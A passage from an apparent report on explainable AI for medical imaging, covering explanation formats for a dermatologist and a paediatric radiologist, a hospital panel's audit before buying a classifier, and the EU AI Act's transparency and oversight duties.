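In the invented lesion example, the dermatologist wants to know how much each sign counted and whether the label depends on the ruler mark. The best explanation for her names and outlines the signs and the ruler mark, and shows beside each the melanoma probability when that part of the image is covered. The probability is 0.90 for the full image, and it falls to 0.40 with the veil covered, 0.60 with the irregular network covered and 0.80 with the ruler mark covered. She can take in these numbers in the thirty seconds she has.

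This design works with an existing classifier, but the team has to train one detector for the clinical signs and another for common artefacts. The detectors only select the areas to outline and cover. The classifier produces the probabilities, so the team must check that these don't depend heavily on how the software fills the covered areas.

A row of similar lesions with the predicted diagnosis is a poor choice here because it supports whatever label the classifier gives, even though the framework would allow exemplars for a holistic judgement. In the survey on ABELE, generated images raised participants' confidence most in the case that the classifier had got wrong. Real lesions of both diagnoses, shown with their biopsy results, would be a better second format for the dermatologist to open if she still disagrees with the classifier.

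Trials with dermatologists give some support for naming and outlining features. The case for adding the probabilities comes from reasoning about the dermatologist's question rather than from trials, so the team should test that part with readers.

### Bone age for a paediatric radiologist

Bone age is an estimate of a child's skeletal maturity, usually from an X-ray of the hand and wrist. Radiologists often make it by comparing the X-ray with an atlas of reference images, so exemplars suit the way they already work. The team should use the model's own vectors to find the X-rays nearest to the child's, include only children of the same sex, and print the reference bone age under each. Showing only an atlas image for the predicted age would illustrate the prediction but reveal nothing about the model.

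The spread of the reference ages is informative as well. Suppose the model estimates 10.5 years for two girls:

| Patient | Bone ages of the five nearest X-rays | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First girl | 10.2, 10.4, 10.5, 10.6, 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Second girl | 8.8, 9.6, 10.4, 11.5, 12.2 | 10.5 |

For the second girl, the model treats hands with very different reference ages as similar, so the radiologist should rely more on her own reading. She can also place each patient's X-ray in the row by eye. If she puts it between 9 and 9.5 years, she knows roughly how far her reading is from the model's, and in which direction.

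A saliency mask is a poor choice for explaining bone age estimates, because bone age depends on growth plates and small bones throughout the hand and wrist, not on a single abnormality. A mask could mark the same joints in an 8-year-old and a 12-year-old without showing whether the model classified those joints as immature or mature.

The framework allows a counterfactual image of the same hand at a different bone age, which would show the direction of change. But the generator would have to alter many growth plates consistently, and generators often handle small structures poorly, so real X-rays are the safer choice for now.

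The recommendation to use exemplars for bone age rests mainly on argument rather than evidence. In the most similar reader study described earlier, prototype explanations gave no clear benefit to clinicians estimating fetal age from ultrasound. Paediatric radiologists might benefit more because they are more used to matching images to ages, but a team would have to test that.

### A hospital panel before a purchase

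A panel deciding whether to buy a classifier needs to know how it behaves across many patients. *Explainable AI in radiology*, a white paper from the Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology, says that explanation techniques reveal much less about individual decisions than about global processes such as model development. The panel should therefore choose a global audit that combines error rates for different patient groups with tests that mask or change suspected shortcuts in many images.

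A vendor's gallery of convincing heatmaps was rejected because the vendor chooses the cases, and a few good examples are weak evidence of how the heatmaps perform on other cases. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a mammography study in which the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion only 41% of the time. The panel also can't assume that anyone has tested the explanations. The same review cites a survey in which 179 radiology studies used explanation techniques and only one formally measured their quality.

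Before signing a contract, the panel should ask for:

- accuracy at outside hospitals and in each relevant patient group;
- faithfulness tests of the exact version for sale;
- permission to run the classifier on altered images;
- notice of every update, with the tests repeated;
- a plan for monitoring errors after installation.

The vendor can supply much of this without taking up hospital clinicians' time. Monitoring probably needs the most explicit commitment. GE HealthCare cites interviews with 16 radiologists in which the usual monitoring method was still to compare AI outputs with finished reports by hand.

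*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* suggests that hospitals could use LIME and SHAP only for later audits of predictions with less than 85% confidence. That would save computation but miss cases where a shortcut made the classifier confident. An audit should also include confident predictions, especially those that were wrong.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk systems. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 13* requires such systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of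 the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Neither article prescribes an explanation technique, and the Act's individual right to an explanation doesn't apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for these devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rules could still change, because a proposed revision of medical device law, described by the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), would also change how the Act treats medical devices by amending its list of product laws. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on the revision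 in December.
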